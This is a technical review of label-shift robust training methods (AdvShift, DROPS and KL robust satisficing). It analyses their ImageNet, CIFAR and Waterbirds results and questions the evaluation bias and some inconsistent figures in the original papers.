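In the first two rows, the better method differs from the other both in solving for the mixture exactly and in resampling the data. In the CVaR rows, both methods solve for the weights exactly, and resampling once per pass still gains half a point when translating into English, though nothing in the other direction. So at least part of the advantage probably comes from resampling. The experiment also had only four groups, each with a lot of data, so its running losses were much less noisy than those of 1,000 ImageNet classes would be.

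Most work on the exact KL-ball problem puts weights on individual examples. *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a KL penalty without a radius and leaves the KL constraint as an open question, because the adversary has too many weights to store and update. Storage isn't a problem for label shift, which needs only one weight per class. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) later gave algorithms for the KL constraint.

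Noise in the estimates is a more serious problem. Suppose every ImageNet class has a true loss of 1, so no label distribution is worse than any other. An exact adversary with a radius of 0.1 that used AdvShift's estimates from a single batch would find a worst-case loss of about 1.35. This is because it would favour the classes that happened to have many images in the batch. A running average with β = 0.999 would reduce this error to less than 0.01, but it would take several hundred steps to reflect changes in the network.

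Even then, the exact adversary overreacts to small differences in loss, because it uses the whole radius however small the differences are. If three balanced classes have running losses of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the worst π at r = 0.1 is (0.224, 0.224, 0.552). If noise then changes the losses to 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00, the first class's share jumps from 22% to 55%. The worst-case loss hardly changes, but the weight on every example of that class more than doubles. Starting from p with η = 0.1, AdvShift's adversary would need about 900 steps to turn a loss gap of 0.01 into such a difference in weights, and much of the noise would average out in that time.

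It is worth keeping AdvShift's gradual steps and replacing its fixed pull-back. An adversary could take the same multiplicative step and, if the result fell outside the ball, use bisection to find the α that brings it back exactly to the boundary. This would remove the overshoot with almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues tested neither this variant nor an exact adversary.

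## AdvShift tested on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

AdvShift's adversary only approximates the worst label distribution, so the method has to prove itself in experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested it in four steps:

1. Train a network on the training images.
2. Measure its error on each class, using separate validation images.
3. Choose a test radius τ and find the label distribution within τ nats of the training one that gives the highest validation error.
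4. Record that error, repeat step 3 for other values of τ, and plot the results as a curve.

The exponential tilt solves the problem in step 3, so one trained network is enough to compute the whole curve, with almost no extra computation. The curve starts at the network's average error and levels off at its error on the worst class. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with ordinary training on ImageNet, the curve rises from about 24% to about 80%.

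### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 90 passes through the training data and ran each method ten times. All the methods took about the same time. AdvShift had four rivals:

- ordinary training (ERM), which is the baseline;
- balanced training, which gives every class the same total weight;
- the agnostic method of Mohri and colleagues, which lets the adversary choose any label distribution;
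- training with fixed class weights, taken from the baseline's worst label distributions at 1, 2 and 3 nats.

AdvShift reduced the worst-case error more than the other methods did. The reduction was about 8 points on the training images at large values of τ but only about 2.5 points on the validation images, so more than two thirds of the improvement did not carry over to new images. If the 2.5-point reduction applies near the worst class, where the baseline's error is about 80%, AdvShift removes only about 3% of the mistakes there.

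ImageNet's training classes are nearly equal in size, so balanced training had little imbalance to correct. Class size also doesn't explain which classes are hard, since the three with the highest error (cassette player, maillot and water jug) all have the same number of training images.

The agnostic method either changed its class weights so slowly that the result resembled ERM, or so fast that training failed. Its step size is hard to set because the method adds a multiple of the loss to each class's weight. With 1,000 classes, a weight is about 0.001, so a step size of 0.001 and a loss of 1 double it in one step, before normalization. AdvShift multiplies the weight instead, and at η = 0.1 the same loss raises it by about 10%. Zhang and colleagues credit AdvShift's success to this kind of update. But the agnostic method also has no radius to limit the shift, and AdvShift itself became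 unstable at large radii, so the small radius may matter just as much.

Fixed weights did not lower the error on the hard classes, and they significantly raised it on the easy ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network underfits because it has to learn difficult patterns from the start of training. The fixed weights were also much more extreme than AdvShift's. At 3 nats the effective number of classes is 50, so most of the 1,000 have very little influence on training. AdvShift did best at a radius of 0.1. Testing fixed weights at 0.1 nats would show whether the benefit comes from changing the weights during training or just from keeping them mild, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

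AdvShift's weights stayed mild. The adversary soon gave a small fraction of the classes nearly twice the average weight, and its distribution changed little after that. If that fraction was a tenth and the other classes had equal weights, the adversary's distribution was only 0.04 nats from the training distribution.

### The training radius did not predict robustness

If AdvShift solved its training problem exactly, no network of the same design could have a lower worst-case training loss at τ = 1 than one trained with radius r = 1.

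In the experiments, however, a training radius of 0.1 gave the best results overall. Smaller radii gave smaller gains, and larger ones made training increasingly unstable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the radius r does not correspond to a particular level of robustness, even on the training images. They suspect this is because the network's expressiveness interacts with the data distribution.

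Simpler explanations may lie in the algorithm itself. The step that pulls the adversary's label distribution back into the ball overshoots, so the distribution can stay well inside the ball for much of the training. Clipping each class loss at 2 gives all the very hard classes the same loss. Training also minimizes the loss, while the test measures the error. Whatever the reason, a user has to find r by trial and error, and a network trained with r = 0.1 has no guarantee for populations within 0.1 nats of the training distribution.

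Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately by trial and error and mention no extra data for this. If they used the validation images, the results are biased towards methods with more settings to tune, and AdvShift has more than ERM.

They also varied AdvShift's two stabilisers, the clip on the class losses and the constant ε added to the adversary's shares. Setting the clip too high or too low raised the validation error, but the network still did better than the baseline. Without ε, performance worsened quickly as the adversary's radius grew, and too large an ε also hurt performance. On balanced data, adding the same constant to every share pulls the adversary back towards the training distribution, so a large ε acts much like a smaller radius. Elsewhere the paper states that AdvShift beats the baselines even without the two stabilisers, so the network without ε may still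 have been ahead.

### Results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small images in 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on it and again found that AdvShift consistently improved on ERM. The agnostic method did better than on ImageNet and eventually matched AdvShift at large test radii, where it should do well because it trains for the worst class. Its task was also easier than on ImageNet because a batch of a given size contains ten times as many images per class, which makes the class losses less noisy.

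Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting often does little for a network that can fit its training data perfectly, but ResNet-18 was too small to do so on CIFAR-100. ERM must also have misclassified some ImageNet training images, or AdvShift could not have gained 8 points there. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to make robust training work when the classes are balanced and the network fits all the training data.

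### Whose worst case?

The paper describes its test in two inconsistent ways. In the four steps above and the caption of the main plots, each network is tested on the label distribution that is worst for that network. The appendix plots the absolute errors, which should be the same results before subtracting the baseline's error. But the caption there says that every network is tested on the label distribution that is worst for the baseline. Both captions report a reduction of more than about 2.5 points.

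The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the baseline has error rates of 10%, 20% and 40% on three balanced classes A, B and C, and a robustly trained network has error rates of 15%, 35% and 25%.

| Test radius τ | Baseline on its own worst mix | Robust network on the baseline's worst mix | Robust network on its own worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.01 | 25.1% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
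| 0.1 | 29.0% | 25.8% | 28.6% |
| 0.5 | 35.7% | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| 1.10 (ln 3) | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |

At τ = 0.1, the robust network appears to be 3.2 points better when both networks are tested on the baseline's worst label mix, but only 0.4 points better when each is tested on its own worst mix. At the largest radius, the gains are 15 and 5 points, respectively. The two measures differ because the robust network improved on class C partly by doing worse on class B, and a mix chosen using only the baseline's errors would not target B.

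ImageNet may contain a case like this, since it has one class called "maillot" and another called "maillot, tank suit". If photographs of the two look alike, a network can get better at one only by getting worse at the other. Such a swap would count as progress in a test on the baseline's worst mix, which includes a lot of maillots.

A network's error on its own worst mix is never lower than its error on another network's, so the appendix's test, which uses the baseline's worst mix, can understate the worst-case error of every method except the baseline. The test does show how much a new network would help in the population where the old one has its highest error. For a fair comparison, though, both should also be tested on the new network's worst mix. On class B, the robust network's worst, the baseline has an error of 20% and the robust network 35%. Only the test on each network's own worst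 mix gives a limit on the error that holds throughout the ball.

### How concentrated is a shift of 1 nat?

According to a plot caption, the baseline's worst label distribution is concentrated on a few hard labels at τ = 1, but the effective number of classes at that τ is still 368. In the main text, the same remark is about τ = 3.

For a more detailed check, we can assume that class errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 17 points. This is crude, since it makes some errors negative, but it puts the highest of 1,000 errors near 80%, as in the real network. At τ = 1, the ten hardest classes would make up about 18% of the population, and about 80 classes would make up half. At τ = 3, the ten hardest would make up nearly 60%. So the description fits 3 nats much better than 1, at least if the plot uses KL(π‖p).

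Zhang and colleagues also write that performance at τ = 3 reflects the worst label distribution that can happen in reality. It is easy to imagine a population with only about 50 of the 1,000 classes, such as the photographs from one kitchen, but it is much less likely that those classes would be the 50 hardest for the network to classify.

### Choosing the worst classes and scoring them on the same images

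ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. For a class with a true error of 24%, the measured error has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 50), or about 6 percentage points. An adversary that chooses classes by measured error therefore picks some that are hard and some whose measured error is high by chance.

If every class had a true error of exactly 24%, no label shift could raise the true error. The measured worst-case error would still be about 27% at τ = 0.1 and 33% at τ = 1, and the worst class would appear to have an error of about 45%.

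Repeating the training ten times doesn't reveal the problem, because every run uses the same validation images. The spread between runs measures how much the training varies, but not how much the result depends on those particular images.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in tests of whether a model treats social groups equally. Common summaries of the differences between groups, such as the gap between the best and the worst, are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Naive bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't solve this because each new sample adds its own noise.

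The excess in the variance is the average sampling variance of the groups, which one can estimate and subtract. (When Lum and colleagues use bootstrapping, they also correct for the noise it adds.) In their example with real data, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after this correction. The correction is also useful for label shift. At a small radius, the worst-case error is about mean + √(2τ · variance), so using the corrected variance removes most of the bias.

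When each network faces its own worst mix, chance inflates both measured errors by similar amounts, so much of the bias cancels in the comparison. It does not cancel when both networks face the baseline's worst mix, because that mix gives extra weight to classes where chance raised the baseline's measured error. For example, two networks could have identical true errors, spread over the classes as in the normal example, with a standard error of 6 points for each class. At τ = 1, the second network would appear about 2.8 points better than the baseline if their chance errors were independent. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on many of the same images, however, and with a correlation of 0.5 between the chance errors, the second would appear 1.4 points better. Either figure is large compared with the 2.5 points that Zhang and colleagues report, so it matters which of the two tests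 they ran.

### Splitting the validation data

*De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) uses the term "double-dipping" for estimating a quantity and then evaluating a result that depends on it with the same data. Sample splitting is the simplest way to avoid this. For ImageNet, it would mean using 25 validation images per class to choose the worst label distribution and the other 25 to measure the error under that distribution. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves and averages the results, so every image contributes to the final figure.

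With the split, luck in the first half no longer affects the score. But class errors are noisier with 25 images than with 50, so the chosen distribution is usually not quite the worst one, and the result is too low on average. The usual method is too high on average, so the two are useful together. In the normal example at τ = 1, the true worst-case error is about 48%. The usual method gives 49% on average, and splitting the images into halves gives 45%. Splitting them into ten parts, then choosing the distribution on nine and scoring it on the tenth, gives 46%.

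*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) noted that researchers had given much more attention to training against the worst case than to estimating it accurately. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) address estimation in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They also argue that the 2020 paper's estimator isn't free of bias in the way the paper claims. They consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data, rather than a KL ball, and let the user choose which attributes may define a subpopulation. The worst case is then the average of the highest expected losses, or CVaR.

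Their procedure predicts the loss from the attributes on one part of the data and identifies the worst subpopulation. It corrects the prediction with the actual losses on another part, then repeats this with the parts swapped and averages the results. If the only attribute is the class, this amounts to choosing the hardest classes on some images and measuring their errors on others. The method also gives confidence intervals, but the theorem behind them assumes that the expected loss varies continuously around the cutoff for the worst subpopulation, which isn't true for a finite list of classes.

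Li and colleagues also suggest starting from the highest error that a user can accept and finding the smallest subpopulation for which the model still meets it. A user can do the same with a curve over τ. If the limit is 30% in the three-class example, the baseline stays within it for every shift of up to 0.14 nats, and the robust network for every shift of up to 0.20 nats. Someone deciding whether to deploy a network may find this easier to use than a worst-case error at an arbitrary radius.

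### Shifts chosen in advance

The worst population in a ball may never occur, and many experiments instead use test populations chosen without looking at the classifier's errors. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* draws 50 random test populations for each setting from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random class shares. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) uses a similar approach on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, averaging over 100 trials, and also tests long-tailed populations with the classes in random order. It reports KL divergences between the estimated and true class shares, which measure the quality of the estimate rather than the size of the shift.

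Random shifts suit these papers, whose methods try to estimate the new class shares, but are a weak test of a fixed classifier's robustness. If the draws favour no class, the average error over many of them approaches the classifier's error on balanced data, however unevenly its mistakes are spread across classes. For example, if the error rates of 1,000 classes have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and a Dirichlet distribution makes every set of class shares equally likely, a typical draw is 0.42 nats from balanced. It changes the overall error by about half a point, while the worst shift of the same size adds about 16 points.

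Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, create label shifts with the same exponential tilt that an adversary would use, but replace the errors with random scores. They set every shift to 0.1 nats, the radius at which AdvShift trained best, and call this mild. A shift of this size turns two equally common classes into a split of about 72% to 28%. They use the shifted data to train a model that makes predictions from tables, not to test robustness.

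*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report the size of each label shift in nats. Its test used images of cats, dogs and wild animals from a generative model. The training data ranged from balanced classes to a 70%, 20% and 10% split, a shift of 0.29 nats, while the test set stayed the same. Accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.4%. Adding strong noise to the images in a balanced training set reduced accuracy to 76.9% on average, although the three runs varied widely. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size.

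This does not contradict the ImageNet results. The shift was in the training data and was not chosen to hurt the classifier. The classifier was also too accurate for label shift to do much harm. Its error averaged 2.3% over three balanced classes, so even if every mistake fell in a single class, a shift of 0.29 nats in the test set could raise the error to at most about 5%.

The reported KL divergences are not evidence that noise does more damage per nat than a shift in class shares. The main text describes the two kinds of shift as comparable in KL divergence, but the divergence defined and listed in the appendix covers only class shares and is close to zero for the runs with noise alone.

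## DROPS: reweighting the outputs of a trained classifier

AdvShift requires a full training run for each radius. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) introduces DROPS, which trains a network once in the ordinary way and then multiplies its output probabilities by a separate number for each class. DROPS chooses these numbers for the worst label distribution in a ball, so changing the radius requires only a short calculation.

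They aim for a high δ-worst accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all class weightings π within divergence δ of a reference distribution u:

min_π Σ_y π_y (1 − e_y), subject to KL(π‖u) ≤ δ

The δ-worst accuracy is one minus the worst-case error in a KL ball of radius δ centred on u instead of the training distribution p. The user can choose u, which is uniform by default. With a uniform u, the δ-worst accuracy at δ = 0 is the mean of the class accuracies. At δ = 1, the adversary can put up to 69% of the population in one class if there are ten classes, and up to 36% if there are 100.

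### The best scores for a robust target

Suppose first that the adversary's distribution π is fixed. By the importance-weighting identity, the expected loss of a scoring function f under π is an average over inputs from the training population:

E_x [ Σ_y (π_y / p_y) p(y|x) ℓ(y, f(x)) ]

If f can be any function, it can minimise the bracket separately for each input x. Wei and colleagues assume a proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the scores equal the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is an example. Once rescaled to sum to one, the numbers (π_y / p_y) p(y|x) are a set of class probabilities, so the best scores are

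f_y(x) ∝ (π_y / p_y) p(y|x)

This is the correction that Saerens and colleagues apply when they know the new class shares.

In the robust problem, π also depends on f. As in training for the worst class, the robust scorer is the best scorer for the least favourable π, but here π must lie in the ball. Wei and colleagues prove this with Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because the expected loss is linear in π and, when the loss is convex, convex in f. The only unknowns are therefore the class shares in that π, however complicated the network is.

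DROPS replaces the true p(y|x) with the network's estimate p̂(y|x) and predicts the class with the highest (π_y / p_y) p̂(y|x). (Wei and colleagues write this product as (g_y / π̂_y) · η̂_y(x).)

A network computes a score z_y for each class, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to get probabilities. Multiplying a probability by π_y / p_y is therefore the same as adding ln(π_y / p_y) to its logit, so DROPS is a form of logit adjustment.

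Standard post-hoc logit adjustment is designed for equal class shares and predicts the class with the highest z_y − c ln p_y. The constant c sets the strength of the correction, and c = 1 follows from Bayes' rule. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes its use on long-tailed data, where a few classes are common and many are rare. The most common snake species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. With c = 1, the correction raises the rarest species' logit by 7.2 relative to that of the most common species.

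When u is uniform and π is an exponential tilt of it, the DROPS score is, up to a constant,

z_y − ln p_y + e_y / λ

The first two terms are ordinary logit adjustment, and the third is a bonus for classes with a high error.

### A prediction that changes class

Suppose classes A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the training data, and the classifier's error rates on validation images from these classes are 10%, 20% and 40%. With δ = 0.1 and a uniform reference distribution, λ is 0.283 and the worst label distribution is 18.8% A, 26.8% B and 54.4% C. The table shows the calculation for one image.

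| Scores | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | 70% | 20% | 10% | A |
| Ordinary logit adjustment | 41% | 24% | 35% | A |
| DROPS | 23% | 19% | 58% | C |

Dividing by the training shares narrows A's lead, and the extra weight for C's high error then puts C ahead. If the network's probabilities are right, 70% of such images in the training population show A, so answering C would usually be wrong there. C is the better answer only in populations where it is much more common.

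### Three alternating updates

Changing the scores changes the class errors, and with them the worst π. DROPS therefore starts from the trained network and repeats three updates on a validation set:

1. Adjust the multiplier, using a step size s: λ ← λ − s(δ − KL(π‖u)). If π is outside the ball, λ rises and the next tilt is weaker.
2. Set the adversary's shares to the exponential tilt, π_y ∝ u_y exp(e_y / λ), using the current errors on the validation images.
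3. Rescale the network's original probabilities by the new π_y / p_y.

The second update jumps straight to the best response for the current λ, which can make the procedure swing back and forth. For example, a large bonus for C lowers its error but raises A's, so the next round favours A. The final scorer smooths out these swings by averaging the scorers from all the rounds. An average of differently rescaled probabilities is usually not a single rescaling, so the program has to keep one set of multipliers per round. This takes little memory, since the usage notes for Wei and colleagues' released code give an example with only 25 rounds.

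### What the guarantee requires

Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the averaged scorer's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most a constant times

√(log(L|F|) / n) + E_x [ Σ_y |p̂(y|x) − p(y|x)| ]

Here n is the number of validation examples, L is the number of classes and |F| measures how many different rescalings are possible. The first term halves when n quadruples, and it grows slowly with the confidence required. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and more validation data doesn't reduce it.

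The second term is stricter than a measure of calibration, which is how Wei and colleagues describe it. A classifier that gives every image the same probabilities, equal to the classes' shares of the training data, is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't distinguish one image from another. Rescaling them could only change which class it predicts for all the images.

Even ordinary calibration is a problem here, since Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* that networks trained on long-tailed data are more miscalibrated and overconfident than others. The example command for DROPS nevertheless has its calibration option switched off.

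The theorem also requires enough validation examples of the rarest class. For 95% confidence, it requires about 11,900 validation examples in total if they are as imbalanced as the most skewed CIFAR-10 training set in the experiments below. If the classes are balanced, it requires about 480 for ten classes and 6,600 for 100. Wei and colleagues had 5,000, which is enough for CIFAR-10 but not CIFAR-100.

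The second update in their experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem requires a convex, proper loss and covers an update that changes π gradually. The update they used needs only the accuracy on each class. This corresponds to the 0-1 error, which is neither convex nor proper.

### Results on long-tailed CIFAR

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To make it long-tailed, researchers delete images so that class sizes fall exponentially. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. For a ratio of 100, the class sizes in Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) start at 5,000, 2,997 and 1,796 and end at 83 and 50. Wei and colleagues used the same kind of design for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ratios of 10, 50 and 100. They set aside a tenth of the original training data as a balanced validation set, tested on the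 original balanced test images and ran each method five times.

The table gives test accuracies at an imbalance ratio of 100. DROPS used a radius of 0.9.

| Method | CIFAR-10: mean | δ = 1 | Worst class | CIFAR-100: mean | δ = 1 | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with cross-entropy | 69.3% | 43.3% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| AdvShift | 69.4% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 38.4% | 10.7% | 2.1% |
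| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 77.9% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 43.7% | 14.3% | 3.4% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 75.5% | 71.6% | 43.2% | 25.6% | 8.6% |

DROPS did best on all three measures on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its mean accuracy was half a point below logit adjustment's, but its accuracy at δ = 1 was 11 points higher. It still misclassified more than 90% of the examples in the worst class.

However, the δ = 1 figure for DROPS on CIFAR-10 can't be right if the other two figures are. With ten classes, an adversary at δ = 1 can put 68.9% of the population in the worst class and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. DROPS would then have an accuracy of 0.689 × 71.6% + 0.311 × 81.1% = 74.6%. The δ-worst accuracy is a minimum, so it can't be higher than 74.6%, even when averaged over five runs.

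The reported δ = 1 accuracy of DROPS also exceeds the limit at the other two ratios. It is 86.2% at a ratio of 10, where the limit is 84.6%, and 79.4% at a ratio of 50, where the limit is 78.7%. Every other method in the CIFAR-10 comparison stays within its limit. One possible explanation is that Wei and colleagues scored DROPS with class weights chosen on validation images, which would not be the worst weights for the test images.

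The error doesn't change the ranking at a ratio of 100. The true value must lie between the worst-class accuracy of 71.6% and the limit of 74.6%, so DROPS leads logit adjustment by 7 to 10 points rather than the reported 11. At a ratio of 10, the reported lead of 3.7 points shrinks to at most 2.1 and might disappear.

The CIFAR-100 figures stay within the corresponding limit, but the gain at the smallest radius is oddly large. Wei and colleagues varied the radius used to fit DROPS from 0.1 to 1.3. At a ratio of 100, the δ = 1 accuracy was 24.3% at the smallest radius and never rose above 26.2%. They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to the radius. But at a radius of zero, DROPS is the same as logit adjustment with c = 1, and post-hoc logit adjustment scored only 14.3%. Nearly all of the gain would have to come from the first 0.1 nats. The first step away from the centre does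 have the largest effect, but a ten-point gain is large for such a mild tilt, especially when the worst-class accuracy rose by less than three points.

The Balanced-Softmax result is also anomalous. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) treats this training loss as another name for the logit-adjusted loss, but in the CIFAR-10 comparison at a ratio of 100, Balanced-Softmax has a mean accuracy of 35.6% and the logit-adjusted loss has 77.5%. A difference that large suggests a failed training run or a reporting error.

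Wei and colleagues also tested DROPS with the reversed divergence after fitting it with the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, it outperformed the other methods across the range of radii. This is a mild test because the worst case under either divergence depends on the same ten class accuracies and the same worst class. At δ = 1, the reversed ball allows one class to make up 76% of the population, compared with 69% for the ordinary ball. A classifier with more even accuracies tends to do well under either divergence.

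### Where the ball is centred

AdvShift did much worse than DROPS, and hardly better than ERM in mean accuracy. But AdvShift, as Zhang and colleagues define it, targets a ball centred on the class shares in the training data, while DROPS and the test measure use one centred on the uniform distribution. The two centres nearly coincide on ImageNet, where the classes are almost equal in size, but are far apart on long-tailed data.

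The next table shows how far the uniform distribution is from the training class shares in long-tailed CIFAR-10, along with the reported accuracies at δ = 1.

| Imbalance ratio | Distance of uniform from training shares | AdvShift | Post-hoc logit adjustment | DROPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 nats | 80.7% | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| 50 | 0.68 nats | 60.4% | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| 100 | 0.91 nats | 48.2% | 64.5% | 75.5% |

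Logit adjustment has no adversary and aims at equal class shares. On CIFAR-10, its lead over AdvShift grows from 2 points to 16 as the training shares move further from uniform. At a ratio of 100, that lead is about 60% of DROPS's reported lead over AdvShift, so DROPS's advantage there seems to come mostly from choosing the right centre. The centre matters less on CIFAR-100, where logit adjustment closes only a quarter of the gap between AdvShift and DROPS.

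The radius matters too. AdvShift did best on ImageNet with a radius of 0.1. If it used the same radius here, at a ratio of 100, and rarer classes had steadily higher losses, the worst distribution in its ball would still have about 15 examples of the most common class for every example of the rarest. By contrast, if the rare classes are the hardest, the worst label distribution in the test at δ = 1 is about 3.8 nats from the training shares.

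Wei and colleagues don't give the radius or centre they used for AdvShift, either in the paper or in the usage notes for their code. They chose the settings of every baseline by its δ = 1 accuracy on the validation images, so they may have tried larger radii. Their significance tests leave out AdvShift and are unreliable in places. On CIFAR-10, the sign of the statistic for post-hoc logit adjustment implies that its mean accuracy was higher than that of DROPS, but it was lower at all three ratios.

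A fairer comparison would give AdvShift the same target. Its pull-back step could use uniform shares instead of the training shares, while the weights on the training examples stayed at π_y / p_y. Wei and colleagues don't report such a run, so their results are weak evidence that adjusting outputs is better than training the network against an adversary.

The uniform centre is also a poor choice for some users. In the pneumonia clinic, where 0.1% of the training patients are ill, ordinary logit adjustment with c = 1 would flag every patient whose estimated chance of pneumonia is above 0.1%, which suits a clinic where half the patients are ill. A better reference is the user's best guess at the population the classifier will be used on, which may well be the training distribution. Wei and colleagues allow any reference, but prove their main theorems for the uniform one.

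### The balanced validation set

DROPS doesn't retrain the network, but it needs labelled examples of every class to estimate the class errors. On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, the rarest class has about 50 training images and about 500 validation images. A user with 500 labelled images of a rare class would normally want to train on most of them.

Wei and colleagues tested this alternative by training the finished network for another 2,000 steps on the validation images. At a ratio of 100, this fine-tuning gave the following results:

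| Method | CIFAR-10: mean | δ = 1 | CIFAR-100: mean | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 79.7% | 69.0% | 44.8% | 21.2% |
| DROPS | 80.2% | 75.5% | 43.2% | 25.6% |

Fine-tuning gave a higher mean than DROPS on CIFAR-100 and a lower δ = 1 accuracy on both datasets, though the DROPS figure for CIFAR-10 is too high. The fine-tuned networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which doesn't target worst-case accuracy. One could also fine-tune on part of the validation data and use the rest to fit the multipliers, but Wei and colleagues didn't try this on CIFAR.

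If the validation set had the same imbalance as the training set, the error estimates for rare classes would be very noisy. Holding out a tenth of a class with 50 images gives only five validation images, so each mistake raises the measured error by 20 percentage points. At λ = 0.283, that increase adds 0.7 to the class's logit and doubles its score relative to the others.

### What rescaling can't fix

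Rescaling the outputs moves the threshold at which the prediction switches from class A to class B, but it doesn't change the order of images when ranked by their score for A relative to B. When the network separates two classes poorly, rescaling can therefore improve accuracy on one only by reducing accuracy on the other.

The problem is common in long-tailed data, where a class with 50 training images may show only a few of the forms it takes at test time. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* points out that logit adjustment relies on the label shift assumption, but a small sample represents the images within a class poorly. *Enhancing Robustness to Class-Conditional Distribution Shift in Long-Tailed Recognition* addresses this by training on altered examples chosen to make the network robust to changes within each class.

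Dividing by the training shares may also be the wrong correction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network's bias towards common classes can differ from what the class sizes suggest, and measures the bias from the network's average output instead. Using this measured bias improved twelve existing results on two large long-tailed image datasets by 0.2 to 1.7 points. DROPS can partly compensate for an error in the correction, because a class still at a disadvantage afterwards has more validation mistakes and so gets a larger bonus.

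The limits of rescaling are clearest when the groups at risk are subdivisions of the classes. Wei and colleagues tested DROPS on Waterbirds and CelebA, which each have two classes and four groups. With only two classes, DROPS chooses a single multiplier, which amounts to moving one threshold. The table gives accuracies over groups, with equal group shares as the reference.

| Method | Waterbirds: mean | δ = 0.5 | Worst group | CelebA: mean | δ = 0.5 | Worst group |
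|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.1% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 81.2% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| DROPS | 88.6% | 80.4% | 77.1% | 89.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.7% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

On CelebA, the new threshold raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points. The network had predicted "blond" far too rarely, which a threshold can correct. However, average accuracy in the training population fell from 95.3% to 90.7%.

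On Waterbirds, the gain was only 6 points. The network there relies partly on the background, and a single threshold for all images can't be adjusted separately for birds on land and birds on water. Group DRO, which trains the network to minimize the loss on the worst group, did better on both datasets, but it needs group labels for the training data.

Retraining only the last layer on a balanced validation set raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.0%, and adding DROPS afterwards made no difference. The original network had therefore learned features that could separate the groups, but a single multiplier couldn't use them. If the group is known at test time, DROPS can use separate multipliers for each value of the attribute. Wei and colleagues suggest this for data from several kinds of sensor, where the source of each input is known.

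### A test on clothing photographs

Liu, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)*, use δ-worst accuracy around the uniform distribution for a benchmark of clothing photographs. They collected over a million images through web searches, sorted them into 12 classes such as sweaters and jackets, and removed many that seemed mislabelled. They made long-tailed versions with the same three imbalance ratios and trained a ResNet-50 five times per method. Jiaheng Wei and Yang Liu worked on both ADC and DROPS, so this is not a fully independent test.

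| Method | δ = 1, ratio 10 | δ = 1, ratio 50 | δ = 1, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 19.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 35.7% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| Logit-adjusted training loss | 56.0% | 53.9% | 49.7% |
| DROPS | 58.1% | 47.1% | 43.4% |

The DROPS figures pass the check that its CIFAR-10 figures failed. DROPS beat post-hoc logit adjustment by more than 20 points at every ratio. At a ratio of 100, its mean accuracy was also higher, at 67.2% against 49.6%. If both methods started from the same network, dividing by the training shares must have been far from the best correction, which fits the argument in *Prior2Posterior*.

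DROPS beat the logit-adjusted training loss at a ratio of 10 but trailed it by about 6 points at the higher ratios, losing the lead it had on CIFAR. Liu and colleagues call these two methods the most robust at every δ and every ratio, although Balanced-Softmax also beat DROPS at ratios of 50 and 100. The Balanced-Softmax results at a ratio of 100 contain an error, because the worst-class accuracy (50.6%) is higher than the δ = 1 accuracy (44.2%).

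## KL robust satisficing: a target loss in place of a radius

AdvShift and DROPS require the user to choose a radius before knowing how large the next shift will be. The new population may lie outside the ball if the radius is too small, and if it is too large, the classifier loses accuracy because it was trained for populations that never occur.

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced in operations research in 2023, replaces the radius with an acceptable loss. Yan and colleagues adapt it to the KL divergence. The user chooses a target T (they write τ), and training looks for the smallest λ such that, for every distribution P,

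expected loss under P ≤ T + λ KL(P‖p)

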